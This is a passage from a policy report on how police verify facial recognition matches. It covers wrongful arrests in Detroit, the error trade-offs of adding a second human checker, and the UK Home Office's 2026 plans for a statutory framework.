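The check first failed when the police compared the photographs. Brothers can look so alike that a second officer might have made the same mistake. During the stop, the officers could also use other information, such as his name and documents, but they continued to treat him as a suspect. A second opinion on the photographs would have helped him less than a clear rule on what evidence of identity should end a stop.

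Green uses the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 to show how blame moves downwards. Police had run a shoplifter's face from a store's security video through facial recognition software, which suggested an old driving licence photograph of Williams. They showed it in a line-up of six pictures to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. Officers arrested Williams at home and held him for about 30 hours.

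In this case, the failure came at the stage meant to corroborate the match. The police appeared to have two separate pieces of evidence, a computer's suggestion and a witness's identification, but both came from the same poor images. The contractor was in effect a second person checking a face, but the police treated her opinion as a different kind of evidence.

Detroit police made a related mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. This time the witness was the victim and had seen the people involved. But facial recognition software had already picked out Woodruff as a lookalike, and a line-up that includes a lookalike can easily mislead an honest witness. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit nobody had described a pregnant suspect. Officers could have noticed her pregnancy at her door, but they held her for about 11 hours.

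Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence. This goes further than the Met's rule that a match is only a lead, because it also covers line-ups, which can make one weak lead look like two pieces of evidence.

### The case for one trained officer

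The police argument is strongest for live alerts, because the person is walking away, the software is seldom wrong, and the officer who approaches can learn more in a minute than a colleague could from the photographs. The ICO (2025) gave this argument some support when it audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police and found that trained staff oversaw the technology and that no decisions were solely automated.

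The Met's figures also suggest that adding a second checker could do more harm than good. Suppose each checker passes 30% of false alerts and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, as in the football club example. With one checker, three of the Met's ten false alerts and about 1,860 of its 2,067 true ones would lead to a stop. An independent second checker would prevent about two of the three mistaken stops, but about 186 more people the police were looking for would not be stopped. Real officers may do better or worse than this, but false alerts are so rare that different error rates are unlikely to reverse the result.

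Critics reply that a count of errors understates the harm. A stop may be short, but Thompson's included a threat of arrest and left him afraid of being misidentified again. Campaigners also object to scanning everyone, which they say treats each passer-by as a potential suspect. Having a second officer check each match would not address that objection. The quality of the single officer's check also varies. The ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces it audited, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

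As with the EU exemption, the argument for a single checker is much weaker for recorded images, where the next step may be an arrest at home. If a second user spent ten minutes on each of the 3,147 matches the Met sent out in six months, the work would take about 20 hours a week. Reviewing all 7,745 searches, so that the second user could not tell which ones the first had approved, would take about 50. That is between half and one and a half full-time posts in a force with tens of thousands of staff. The Met could limit the second check to cases in which an investigator is considering an arrest, which would take even less time.

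### Plans for a facial recognition law

Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that facial recognition has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations. It was published on 4 November 2026 as the government's response to a consultation that had closed in February.

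The plans include an independent watchdog, compulsory testing for bias and a statutory code of practice for the police. A force would have to show that its use of facial recognition was proportionate and based on intelligence. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek an injunction to stop it using the technology.

The Home Office announcement sets no rule on who must verify a match or how many people must agree. The nearest thing is a supportive comment from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who refers to "a real police officer making the final decision". He means one officer, and he presents that officer's decision as a reason to trust the technology.

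William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wants the law to protect that decision. In his consultation response, reported by The Stack, he warned that policing could be reduced to "the automated execution of algorithmic outputs". He has also seen forces run live deployments differently. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he welcomed the government's plans but asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, and which rules would be in the Act and which in the code.

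At that point, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament. A verification rule could still go into the bill or the code. Because live and retrospective searches need different procedures, it would be easier to put detailed requirements in the code, such as a blind second check before an arrest based on a retrospective match. But if the bill does not require verification, a later government could weaken the rule by rewriting the code.
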